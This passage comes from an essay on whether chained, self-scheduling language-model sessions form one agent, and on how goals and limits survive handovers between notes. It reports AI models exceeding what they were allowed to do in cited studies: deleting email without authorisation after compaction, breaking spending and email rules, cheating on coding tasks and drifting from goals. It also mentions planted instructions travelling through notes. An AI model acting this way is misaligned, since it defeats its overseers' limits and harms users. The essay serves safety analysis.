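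Keeling and Street think chatbot characters pass this test. The characters respond to users, so two users with the same wrong expectation would correct it in the same way. The underlying model also doesn't seem to have a coherent psychology of its own that could play the part of the human player. The character belongs to the conversation rather than to any one model, so several models can sustain it, much as a series of men take the name Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*. A character can change gradually and still be the same character, as a person can. But a sudden change, such as a prompt that removes the model's usual restraints, may replace the old character with a new one.

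The case depends on interpretationism, the theory that anything predictable in this way has a mind. Keeling and Street don't try to prove that theory, and they don't claim that characters are conscious. Congdon is more doubtful about the patterns themselves, because a single instruction to play a villain can immediately reverse a model's apparent beliefs. It may then be simpler to describe the model as predicting what suits the context. Keeling and Street accept this for thin characters. If a model is told only "You are a pirate," its pirate talk can be explained without attributing a psychology to it.

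The disagreement suggests an experiment with the library. Two engineers read the store as it stood before session 30 and separately predict what the system will do if a large user asks for two more weeks before the removal. The description "it carries out what the latest note tells it to do" predicts removal on day 37. The description "it wants to get rid of an unsafe function without breaking its users' programs" predicts a delay and perhaps a temporary repair. The experiment would need many such changes, each made in a test copy of the system. If the second description consistently predicted better, the plan would be part of a real pattern in Dennett's sense. The backup script would fail this test, because everything it does can already be predicted from its code.

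### A self-chained system is not a chat

Birch and his critics are arguing about conversations, and a self-chained system differs from a conversation in ways that help both sides.

The loss of the transcript strengthens Birch's argument. He thinks that even a chat, where each step receives every word so far, passes on too little to make the steps one continuing thing. A library session receives only a note of limited length, so it has even less to go on than the doctor with a full transcript. The lack of a conversation is also a problem for Keeling and Street, who say that a character becomes actual only through some real interaction with a user or another model. In most of the 90 sessions, the library system works alone on code. They would have to argue that bug reports and test results can do what a user's replies do in a chat.

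On the other hand, the model writes the note for a later session to use, whereas a chat transcript is a by-product of talking. Carrying out an earlier intention is one of Parfit's direct connections, and session 57 comes close to a clear example when it carries out session 12's plan.

Birch can extend his analogy to cover this. A doctor may write "review the medication in a month" and book the appointment, and a colleague may then carry out the review. The practice has followed a plan, but the doctors are still two people. This seems right, but it also shows that their being two people settles little, since the patient's medication still changes.

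The timer adds another link between sessions, because session 57 wouldn't have happened if session 56 hadn't scheduled it. In a chat, the user brings about the next step. But a cause and its effect can be separate things, as parents and their children are. The timer is much better evidence that the chain can keep itself going than that a single subject persists through it.

Self-chaining weakens the charge of illusion in one respect. The persisting interlocutor illusion is a false impression in a user's mind, and for most of the 60 days the library system has no user. The function disappears on the announced day whether or not anyone has formed an impression of a maintainer. Birch could agree, since he denies that there is a persisting someone, not that text can coordinate events, so his argument gives no reason to expect less coordination.

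### A fork

Suppose a fault in the harness on day 19 starts session 30 twice from the same store, and both copies, A and B, schedule further sessions. A large user tells A it needs more time, and A promises by email to keep the old function until day 50. A records the promise in its note, but B has no record of it, and a later session descended from B removes the function on day 37.

Parfit discussed a human version, in which surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both resulting people are R-related to the original, but they can't both be the original, because they are two people and the original was one. Parfit concluded that identity requires R to hold without branching, and that since branching takes nothing away from either survivor, identity isn't what matters.

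Session 29 is in the same position. A and B both have its plan, its weights and, unless the company intervenes, its permission to publish. On a loosened version of Chalmers's account, there are now two threads that share a beginning. For Beckmann and Butlin, nothing special has happened, because every session was a new virtual instance anyway. The company has broken a promise to a customer because both lines could act on the plan but only one had the information about the promise. Deciding which of them is the real maintainer would not have helped.

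### A merge

Suppose the company discovers the fault on day 25 and wants to combine the two notes. The merged note must fit the usual length limit, so up to half of the text may have to be cut. If the harness keeps every line that contains a date, the next session reads both "remove on day 37" and "keep until day 50". If it keeps the more recently written line, the outcome depends on which branch ran last. The merged session would be R-related to both A and B, but only partly to each.

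Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) explains why no mechanical rule for merging notes is safe. They study groups, such as courts and committees, that have to form consistent views from their members' views. Suppose there had been three branches and the harness had merged their notes by majority vote on each line. All three branches accept that the function should be removed now only if it is unsafe and users have had enough warning.

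| Note | Is the function unsafe? | Have users had enough warning? | Remove it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The merged note is inconsistent even though each of the three notes is consistent, a problem List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. A court can avoid it by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. The harness could follow the same rule, which would mean removing the function even though two of the three notes were against removal. It could also give all three notes to the model and ask for a single consistent one. In either case, the chain has unified views only because something in the system unifies them, and a chain that never merges or checks its notes may not have unified views.

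### A new version of the model

On day 30 the vendor retires the model, and from session 46 a newer version reads the notes. According to the table above, the model has changed but the thread, if there was one, continues. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, a new mind has taken over, though the library already gets a new mind every session. On Keeling and Street's view, whether this is still one continuing thing depends on how similar the versions are.

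A new version of the model can continue the old version's plan without keeping its character. If the old version usually gave complaining users more time and the new one keeps to the published date, the plan has continued but the character arguably has not. A version with much the same temperament might also drop the plan, so a developer who tests for one has not tested for the other.

### One subject or one agent

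Much of the argument so far conflates being one subject with being one agent. A subject is what has experiences, if anything does, and what would be harmed or wronged. An agent, as the term is used here, is something that forms aims and acts on them. Ordinary language rarely separates the two because they nearly always go together in adult humans, but courts and companies routinely do.

According to List and Pettit, a group agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act on both. It doesn't need a mind of its own in any richer sense, and it can outlive all its members. The library chain could meet this description, with the sessions as its members. The code and the note represent how things are, some lines in the note specify goals, and the sessions act. Session 57 doesn't remember session 12, but that counts against the chain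 being one continuing agent about as much as a founder's death counts against a firm continuing to exist.

The standard is low, though. One of List and Pettit's examples of an agent is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. Chalmers calls what users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. This standard is weaker still, because it requires only that people can interpret the system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. Congdon quotes Chalmers admitting that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map would qualify. If the chain is an agent in one of these senses, it can be one agent, but that doesn't settle whether it is an agent in a sense that should worry anybody.

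Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's notes can be part of their mind. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to visit a museum and looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Their conditions are that Otto constantly relies on the notebook, can easily get at its contents, and accepts them automatically. They add, more tentatively, that he must have consciously endorsed the contents in the past.

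The library note meets the first two conditions better than Otto's notebook does, because the harness places it in the input of every session. It is less certain that the model accepts the note automatically, since Zhang and colleagues' models sometimes read an accurate record and then acted against it. The model also may not endorse everything in the note. An outside contributor could plant a sentence in a bug report, a session could copy it into the note without checking it, and later sessions would treat it like any other line.

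A deeper difference is that Otto would still exist without his notebook, with his habits, his friends and his wish to see an exhibition. If the company deletes the note, the model that remains knows nothing about this library beyond what is in its files and its training data. Clark and Chalmers start with someone whose mind then extends into a notebook, so their argument can't establish that there is any such someone in the library's case.

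Brian Hedden takes nearly the opposite view of the notebook in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). He defends time-slice rationality, the thesis that what a person ought rationally to believe or do at a given time depends only on their mental states at that time. For Hedden, a person's belief about what they intended yesterday should play the same role as a belief about what somebody else intended. It can be very good evidence, but it has no special authority just because the intention was their own.

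Hedden's theory is about how agents ought to reason and doesn't predict what a language model will do, but it fits a chain unusually well. Session 57 has access to session 12 only through a report. On Hedden's view, it should weigh that report as it would a message from a competent colleague, checking that the function is unsafe and that nobody has promised an extension. If it does so and then removes the function, the 90 sessions have carried out a month-long plan without any of them being bound by an earlier one, so coordinated action over time doesn't require a persisting self or even the belief in one.

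The two views point to a practical trade-off. If each session accepts its notes automatically, as Otto does, the chain is more unified, but a planted instruction passes down it as easily as a genuine plan. Sessions that treat their notes as testimony are harder to hijack, but more likely to drop a sound plan because they can't confirm the reasons for it. They may also make a series of choices that are each reasonable at the time but turn out badly together, a problem Hedden discusses as diachronic tragedy. For example, every library session might sensibly put off a large clean-up to fix a more urgent small bug, so that by day 60 no session has started it.

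### The sense of "one" that a safety argument needs

Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct answer to the individuation problem. Different answers may suit different purposes, and the purpose here is fairly narrow. Someone who argues that a chain is safe needs to know whether it can pursue an outcome that no single session could bring about.

The relevant kind of unity here is unity of plan. A chain is unified around a plan to the extent that the sessions that can advance it receive it and act on it. The chain is more unified if later sessions also repair the plan when something interferes. A chain can be unified around one plan and not another. In the arithmetic above, the library chain was highly unified around the old function and hardly at all around anything else session 12 had been doing.

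Following a long plan across sessions doesn't require any particular subject, character or model to persist. A safety case based on the claim that every session starts blank, so nothing can carry out a long scheme, therefore fails if the notes can carry the scheme, even if Birch is entirely right that nobody is there. But keeping to a plan for a month doesn't show that a chain of sessions has any interest in its own survival. It may keep setting timers simply because the task isn't finished.

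Some arguments do require a richer sense of "one". To judge whether deleting the note would harm anyone, a company needs to know whether there is a subject that could be harmed. A company that relies on the system's character, such as a habit of checking before it publishes, needs that character to persist even if the model changes.

A model's behaviour may also depend on what it treats as "itself". *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Douglas and colleagues, argues that a language model could coherently identify with its weights, a single conversation, a persona or a whole family of models, and that these identities lead to different behaviour. A system that identified with its weights might try to prevent changes to them, while one that identified with a persona might try to get its transcripts into the next model's training data. In their experiments, telling a model to adopt a different identity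 could change its actions as much as giving it different goals.

The library's developer has some control over this through the wording of the note. The note can present the plan as the next session's own ("I will remove the function on day 37") or as a colleague's proposal ("Session 12 proposed removal on day 37; check that the reasons still hold"). The developer can run both versions from the same starting point and compare how often the sessions renew the timer, question the plan, or object when the company cancels it.

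## Measuring whether goals and limits survive from session to session

A developer can measure how far a plan and its limits carry through a chain of sessions without first deciding who or what persists. The harness builds every input the model receives, so it can log which goals and limits each input contained. Deciding what to count is harder, because a limit can stay unchanged in a file for 60 days and still be missing from the input to the call in which the model violates it.

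### Stored and active

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, base two scores on this distinction. They describe the system at each step by the text in the context window, the contents of the memory store, the harness settings and any documents the system has just retrieved. A goal or limit is active at a step if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. Their example is an assistant meant to protect privacy. The privacy rule is active if it is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every call. If the rule is only in the memory store and the harness hasn't fetched it for this call, it is stored but not active.

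A step here is one model call, tool use or memory write, and a window is a run of consecutive steps, such as a session. Take a set of items that ought to govern the system, say a goal and two limits. The set *occurs* in a window if each item is active at some step, not necessarily the same one. The set is *co-instantiated* if there is at least one step at which all the items are active together. The scores are the shares of windows that pass each test:

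$$P_{\text{weak}} = \frac{\text{windows with occurrence}}{\text{all windows}} \qquad P_{\text{strong}} = \frac{\text{windows with co-instantiation}}{\text{all windows}}$$

The strong score can never exceed the weak one, because if all the items are active together at one step in a window, each of them is active at some step in that window. But a window can count towards the weak score without counting towards the strong one. Perrier and Bennett give the extreme case of a system with one item active only on even steps and another only on odd steps. Any window of two or more steps contains both, so the weak score is 1. The two items are never active together, so the strong score is 0, and the system will fail every task that needs both at once.

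### Ten sessions of the library system

Suppose the library's owner sets a goal, a permission limit and an expiry date: the system should publish a version without the old function, may publish only versions that pass every test, and loses permission to publish on day 40. The developer logs ten sessions and treats each as one window. In six of them the note contained all three items, so the first call received them together.

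In the other four sessions the note contained only the goal, and the model looked up the rest as it went along. To save space, this harness replaces older tool results with a placeholder, which is common practice. One of those sessions went like this:

| Step | Goal active? | Limit active? | Expiry date active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model reads the note | Yes | No | No |
| 2. It opens the permissions file | Yes | Yes | No |
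| 3. It runs the tests, and the harness clears the file's text | Yes | No | No |
| 4. It opens the calendar | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. It publishes the version | Yes | No | Yes |

In all ten sessions, each item was active at some step, so the weak score is 1.0. All three were active at the same step in only six sessions, so the strong score is 0.6. If an examiner asked the model what it may publish, and later asked until when it may publish, the model would probably answer both questions correctly in every session, because it could look up each item separately. But the input at step 5 doesn't include the rule that a failed test blocks a release.

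Even 0.6 may overstate how often all three items are present when the model acts, because co-instantiation only requires them to be together at some step in the window. If the harness had trimmed the limit before the release in two of the six good sessions, all three items would have been present at release in only four of the ten sessions. Perrier and Bennett say that safety limits have to be active together when the system acts, so a developer who cares about releases should score the release step by itself. With a window of a single step, the two scores are equal.

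Two of their other results matter for designing the note. Retrieving more material can lower the strong score, because long retrieved passages may push a compact block of rules out of the context window. Also, if items reach the model only as text, the number active at once can't exceed the available space divided by the length of the shortest item that works. A 2,000-token note whose items each need at least 50 tokens can hold at most 40. A system with 41 such items, all of which must come through the note, would have a strong score of 0 however carefully the model wrote it.

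Perrier and Bennett prove the results above, give a procedure for computing the scores from logs and predict roughly how common designs would rank, but they leave measuring running systems to future work. The scores also show only whether goals and limits are present, not whether the system follows them, and Zhang and colleagues' models sometimes ignored an accurate checklist. A low strong score is therefore a clear warning that something is missing, but a developer who sees a high one still has to check what the system did.

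### What 89 handovers do to a limit

Suppose that a limit exists only in the library's note and that each rewriting of the note keeps it with probability 0.99. Ninety sessions involve 89 handovers, so the chance that the limit reaches the last session is

$$0.99^{89} \approx 0.41$$

A process that looks very reliable at any one handover is more likely than not to lose the limit by the last one. To have a 95 per cent chance of keeping the limit through every handover, the process would need to keep it at each one with a probability of about 0.9994.

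The 0.99 is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that losses are independent and equally likely at every handover. That assumption may well be wrong, since a bluntly worded limit might survive every rewriting while a vaguer one is easy to leave out. If half of all limits always survive and the other half survive each handover with probability 0.98, the average survival rate at the first handover is still 0.99, but a randomly chosen limit's chance of surviving all 89 rises to about 0.58. The calculation also assumes that nothing restores a lost limit. If the harness resends the limit in every session's standing instructions, omitting it from the note does no harm.

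### How much real summaries lose

The closest measurements of these losses come from context compaction. When a transcript gets too long for the context window, the harness has a model summarise it, discards most or all of the original and continues from the summary. This usually happens within a session, but the library system does something very similar between sessions. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) even asks for a "handoff summary for another agent" that includes any important constraints. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever a summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps, and a single session may go through many summaries.

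*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) counts the rules lost through summarising in long programming tasks. The model had to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. The first message set three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one or wrap it. After the first summary, these rules stayed in the model's input only if the summary repeated them. The summarising prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, and another model checked which of the three were missing.

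The last column of this table shows what would have happened if every summary had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first one did, about 31 per cent:

| Summary | Rules missing, out of 3 (measured) | Rules missing at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

The actual losses slowed down, so the simple calculation gets their pattern wrong. One reason is probably that models differ a lot. Summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. The later figures also come only from runs long enough to need that many summaries, and few runs reached a 30th.

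But the 0.99 in the calculation was optimistic for these tasks. Each summary kept on average about 93 per cent of the remaining rules between the 1st and 10th summaries, and about 95 per cent between the 10th and 30th. At a steady 95 per cent, a limit would have about a 1 per cent chance of surviving 89 handovers. The library's model might do better, since its note needs to cover only one session's work at a time. Salle and colleagues also suggest that newer models may write better summaries.

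Losing the rules had little visible effect on how well the models did the work. For the two models with million-token context windows that compacted regularly, scores hardly changed when the harness summarised more often. According to the researchers, the task was fixed and the model's progress was in files, so the model could recover most of what a summary left out by rereading them. But a rule against using the internet leaves no trace in the code. The library has the same weakness, because a session can tell from the code which bugs remain but not which changes the owner has forbidden.

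The same imbalance appeared when people gave the instructions. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a summary. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what not to do or touch. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, which rarely includes prohibitions.

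### Whether the missing limit changes what the system does

A model may still follow a rule that is missing from its summary. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, cheating began before the first summary, so rules lost in summarization can't explain why it started. Two other experiments compared behaviour before and after a summary more directly.

In the first, from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model reviewed an email inbox and suggested messages to delete. It had a tool for deleting email, but the user had told it not to act until told to. Once the transcript passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it. The model then received a scripted message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. The model deleted no email before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 of them.

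The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8 per cent). Repeating the instruction straight after the summary cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because the summary had already changed the task, as in one session where "suggest deletions" had become "delete promotional emails".

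Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a similar comparison on seven models and nine tasks. Each scenario set a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, then gave the model ordinary work and ended with a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in the transcript. After the transcript was summarized once, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from 0 to 59 per cent across models. When Chen never gave the rule, the rate was 47 per cent.

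Chen also tested whether the missing text was the cause. One model, GLM-5.1, obeyed the rule throughout a long, unsummarised transcript, so length alone wasn't the problem. When given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to zero.

Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from a DeepSeek model's. Each condition had only 15 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. When the library's vendor replaces its model, the old model's last note could therefore matter more than how well-behaved the new model is.

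The effect also depended on the kind of rule. Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules against things that models often refuse to do because of their training, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A limit in the weights doesn't depend on the note to carry it between sessions. But the owner's decision that the system may publish only until day 40 can't be in the weights, so it has to be stored outside them.

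Both papers suggest keeping such limits separate from the text being summarised. Chen found that violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but rose by 45 points when it was an entry in memory. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's constraints and append them to each summary. Over 90 per cent of the constraints survived, compared with an average of 17 per cent for the summarising methods they tested. The library's developer could do much the same with a short block of limits that the harness copies into every session and the model can't edit.

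### Drift in the goal itself

A system can also gradually stop pursuing a goal that is still in its context, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt gave the model the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received emails and news stories that encouraged the other goal without directly instructing it to switch. The researchers compared the share of the budget that the model put into stocks suited to its original goal with the share in a run without this pressure. A fall from 80 per cent without pressure to 60 per cent with it would give a drift score of 0.2.

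The experiments covered four models from 2024, with 20 random variations of each run. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift a lot. In a harder version, the model had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong new investment in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, Sonnet did sometimes fail to sell investments left over from the temporary goal. Across the models, drift through inaction, such as keeping those investments, was generally larger than drift through action, such as making wrong new ones.

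When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause. They suspect that models imitate the pattern of behaviour already in the transcript, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. The experiments used a single growing transcript, so they measure drift within a session and are only indirect evidence about drift across a chain of sessions.

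*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a handover. Newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps in the same simulation. These models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and continued it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some others identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered. In a second setting, where the model put emergency room patients in order, most models recovered after a similar handover, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

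In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through but left the model's own earlier work in the transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. If an owner edits the library's standing instructions on day 30, a model that still sees a long record of work under the old instructions may therefore keep following them.

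The successor in these experiments received the whole transcript, while a library session receives only a note. If imitation causes drift, a fresh start should help, because it removes most of the examples to imitate. But a limit can also be lost at a fresh start if the note omits it. A developer who keeps more of the transcript relies less on the note but risks passing on bad habits. OpenAI has also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs. Sending the limits separately from the note reduces the risk of losing them without passing on more of the transcript.

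### Does memory change alignment?

So far, the worry has been that a chain loses what its owner put in. The alignment writer Seth Herd worries more about what it adds. His argument in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent that can't learn on the job is worth much less than one that can, so developers will give agents memory.
2. An agent with memory will store conclusions as well as facts, so that it doesn't have to work them out again.
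3. What an agent believes affects how it applies its goals. Someone who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian without acquiring any new basic value.
4. An agent's effective goals can therefore change during use while its weights stay the same.

In one of Herd's examples, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people concludes that some AI systems count as people, and stores that conclusion. The wording of its goal hasn't changed, but the goal now also covers those systems. Herd thinks it would be hard to block such conclusions without also blocking useful learning. He allows that the change could be for the better, since an agent that reflects on its values might make them more coherent. The early evidence, which he calls noisy, is mostly anecdotes about chatbots that began to claim self-awareness. He proposes testing the idea in simple text environments.

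*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the third step. The researchers stored preferences such as cost-consciousness or impatience in a model's memory, then gave it tasks where those preferences shouldn't apply. In all eight models tested, the preferences changed the settings the model chose when it used tools. Depending on the model, the choices got worse in 38 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 per cent when the memories were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios to bring out the problem, so these rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, the results show that a stored statement about one matter can alter actions in another, without anyone changing the goal.

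The compaction experiments suggest that Herd's account is incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, leaving a sentence out of the summary was enough to make the model start deleting messages, without its reaching any new conclusion about email. Herd may be right that summaries of this kind are the type of memory least likely to change beliefs in the long term, but they can change behaviour after a single rewriting.

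Memory changes what the system effectively pursues, as Herd claims, but it can stabilise a goal as well as shift it. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory systems, argues that agents tend to choose actions that make sense locally and lose sight of the overall objective, and that storing an explicit goal counteracts this. The library's note did this for the plan to remove the old function.

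None of these experiments tests Herd's whole argument, in which the agent reaches a conclusion, stores it and later applies its values differently because of it. The library system would be convenient for such a test. A developer could let one copy keep its own notes for 90 sessions and give a second copy the same bug reports but restore its original note before each session. Every 30 sessions, the developer would give both copies the same difficult requests, such as a user's plea to skip the tests for an urgent fix. If the first copy's answers changed over time and the second's didn't, something in the accumulated notes would be the cause. The developer could then delete lines one by one to see whether it was a new belief or a missing limit.

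### What high and low persistence imply

If the library's goal, limit and expiry date were active together at every release over the 60 days, and the system acted accordingly, that would be good evidence for treating the chain as one agent. Someone who knew the plan in session 12 could predict what the system would do in session 57. It would also be evidence for Parfit's Relation R, if the chain has a psychology at all. It wouldn't be proof, because a backup script's settings also persist perfectly.

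High persistence is not necessarily desirable. Menon and colleagues note that a system that resists drift may also resist correction, and that an inability to stick to a goal currently limits the harm a deceptive system could do. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in some scenarios, after 100 unrelated sessions, later sessions still acted on a goal left in memory, although the unrelated sessions could add to the memory but not delete from it.

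Low persistence weakens the case for calling the chain one agent. If each session pursues whatever its latest input suggests, the chain is better described as a series of tool calls. Low persistence doesn't make the chain safe, however, because goals and limits disappear at different rates. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, handovers lost a goal 6.2 per cent of the time and a prohibition 36.8 per cent of the time. If those losses were independent, about 35 per cent of handovers would pass on the goal without the prohibition, and only about 4 per cent would pass on the prohibition without the goal.

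The strong score is 0.6 whether the four bad sessions lacked the goal or the rule about tests. Without the goal, the system probably published nothing, but without the rule it may have published a broken version to everyone who uses the library. A developer should therefore record whether each item was present at the moment of release, along with what the system did.

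## Applying the tests that separate tools from agents

A chain can keep its goal and limits intact for 60 days and still be no more of an agent than a well-made backup script. Whether it counts as an agent depends on the definition, and according to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, no definition is widely accepted. Researchers have several tests, but some apply to the model alone, some to a single session, and some to the whole deployed system. Two people can apply the same test to the library system and disagree because one is looking at session 57 and the other at all 90 sessions.

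### Reporting an action or carrying it out

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints the argument. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. The driver then decides whether to follow it. He describes tools and agents by their instructions:

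- A tool works out which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then explains the result to the user.
- An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

In most software, a programmer can separate calculating a result from acting on it, and so can choose to build a tool that only displays the result. Karnofsky thought this would make even a very capable system much safer, because such a tool has no reason to trick anybody.

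He applied the test to "the complete software package", including the map on the screen. By that standard, the library system is an agent from its first session, with or without the notes and the timer, because it fixes bugs and publishes versions without anyone's approval.

The company could make the system more like Google Maps by limiting most sessions to writing recommendations. If an engineer reads the recommendations and decides what to do, the system is a tool. But if they go into the note and a later session acts on them, no person reviews them first, and the system as a whole carries out its own advice. Someone who examined only the sessions that write recommendations would still conclude that the system is a tool.

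On this view, repetition alone doesn't make something an agent. Karnofsky suggests that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and produce another tool. The library system also stops at a set point, day 60, but it acts on the world long before then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, had already argued that an AI which only answers questions still needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it didn't address his idea of a tool. In a longer reply, Yudkowsky argued that explaining a result is much harder than it sounds. If a program recommends a protein as a cure for cancer, humans may have to trust its explanation because they can't check that the protein will fold as predicted. If the programmer rewards explanations that users like or understand, the program may find ones that get that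 reaction but give bad advice.

Yudkowsky asks about the search inside the program, whereas Karnofsky asks what the finished package does. How much this difference matters for the library depends on what the engineer can check. A small bug fix is usually easy to review, but a plan to restructure the whole library may be so complicated that the engineer approves it mainly because earlier plans worked.

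### Why people turn tools into agents

Even if tools are safer, people may not keep them as tools. Gwern Branwen gives two reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

The more familiar reason to remove the person is speed. Suppose that each new version of the library takes two hours of the model's time and then waits six hours for a person's approval. An infinitely fast model would cut the total from eight hours to six, while removing the approval step would cut it to two. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step limits what a company can gain by improving the others. As models get faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and removing the person becomes more tempting.

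Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system better at answering questions. A program that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and what to store in an external memory will often do better than one that must use whatever it receives. The library's timer is a modest example, since a model that wakes an hour after a release can get the first fault reports while few people have installed the new version. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also concerns average performance, so a company that worries about rare disasters could accept it and still prefer a tool.

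This argument is about what people will build, and it provides no test for classifying existing systems. Its prediction has held up fairly well for self-waking, as Claude Code's `/loop` and Codex's unreleased Persistent mode show, though the vendors have kept some limits.

### Agency by degrees

Karnofsky's test gives a yes or a no. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, prefer to list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, particularly in combination:

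- Underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to achieve a goal, or it makes predictions over a long period.

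Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, and the user may not be able to choose which papers it includes.

Chan and colleagues write about systems, not models, so on their account it is fair to count the notes, the tools and the timer. The library system then scores high on all four characteristics. The chain makes the most difference to long-term planning, because the removal in session 57 depended on the warning in session 12. *The AI Agent Index* adopts the same four characteristics but defines long-term planning as reasoning about how to approach a problem, making a plan and executing it step by step, which a single session can do in an afternoon.

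Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they define, citing earlier work, as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots have this ability, but Chan and colleagues don't consider them agents, because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. A timer that a model can set to wake itself lets the system run unattended for longer. This makes the system more autonomous by that definition, but may not make it more of an agent.

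In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean the capacity to work out and perform a series of actions without external direction. It is one of their four dimensions of agency, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They profile ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot and Claude 3.5 with its tools, so they also judge a model together with what it can use. In the library system, the self-set timer raises autonomy because nobody has to tell the system when to work. It does little for generality, because the system still looks after only one library.

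Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science, which differ on whether an agent must act over time. In Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A thermostat and a one-minute session both seem to qualify. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone specifying the behaviour in advance. For Franklin and Graesser (1997), an autonomous agent acts over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later.

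The library chain meets the last of Franklin and Graesser's conditions almost literally, because each session writes what the next one reads. It is harder to say whether the chain has its own agenda, because the owner supplied the general task but the model came up with the plan to remove the old function.

### A stateless model inside a loop

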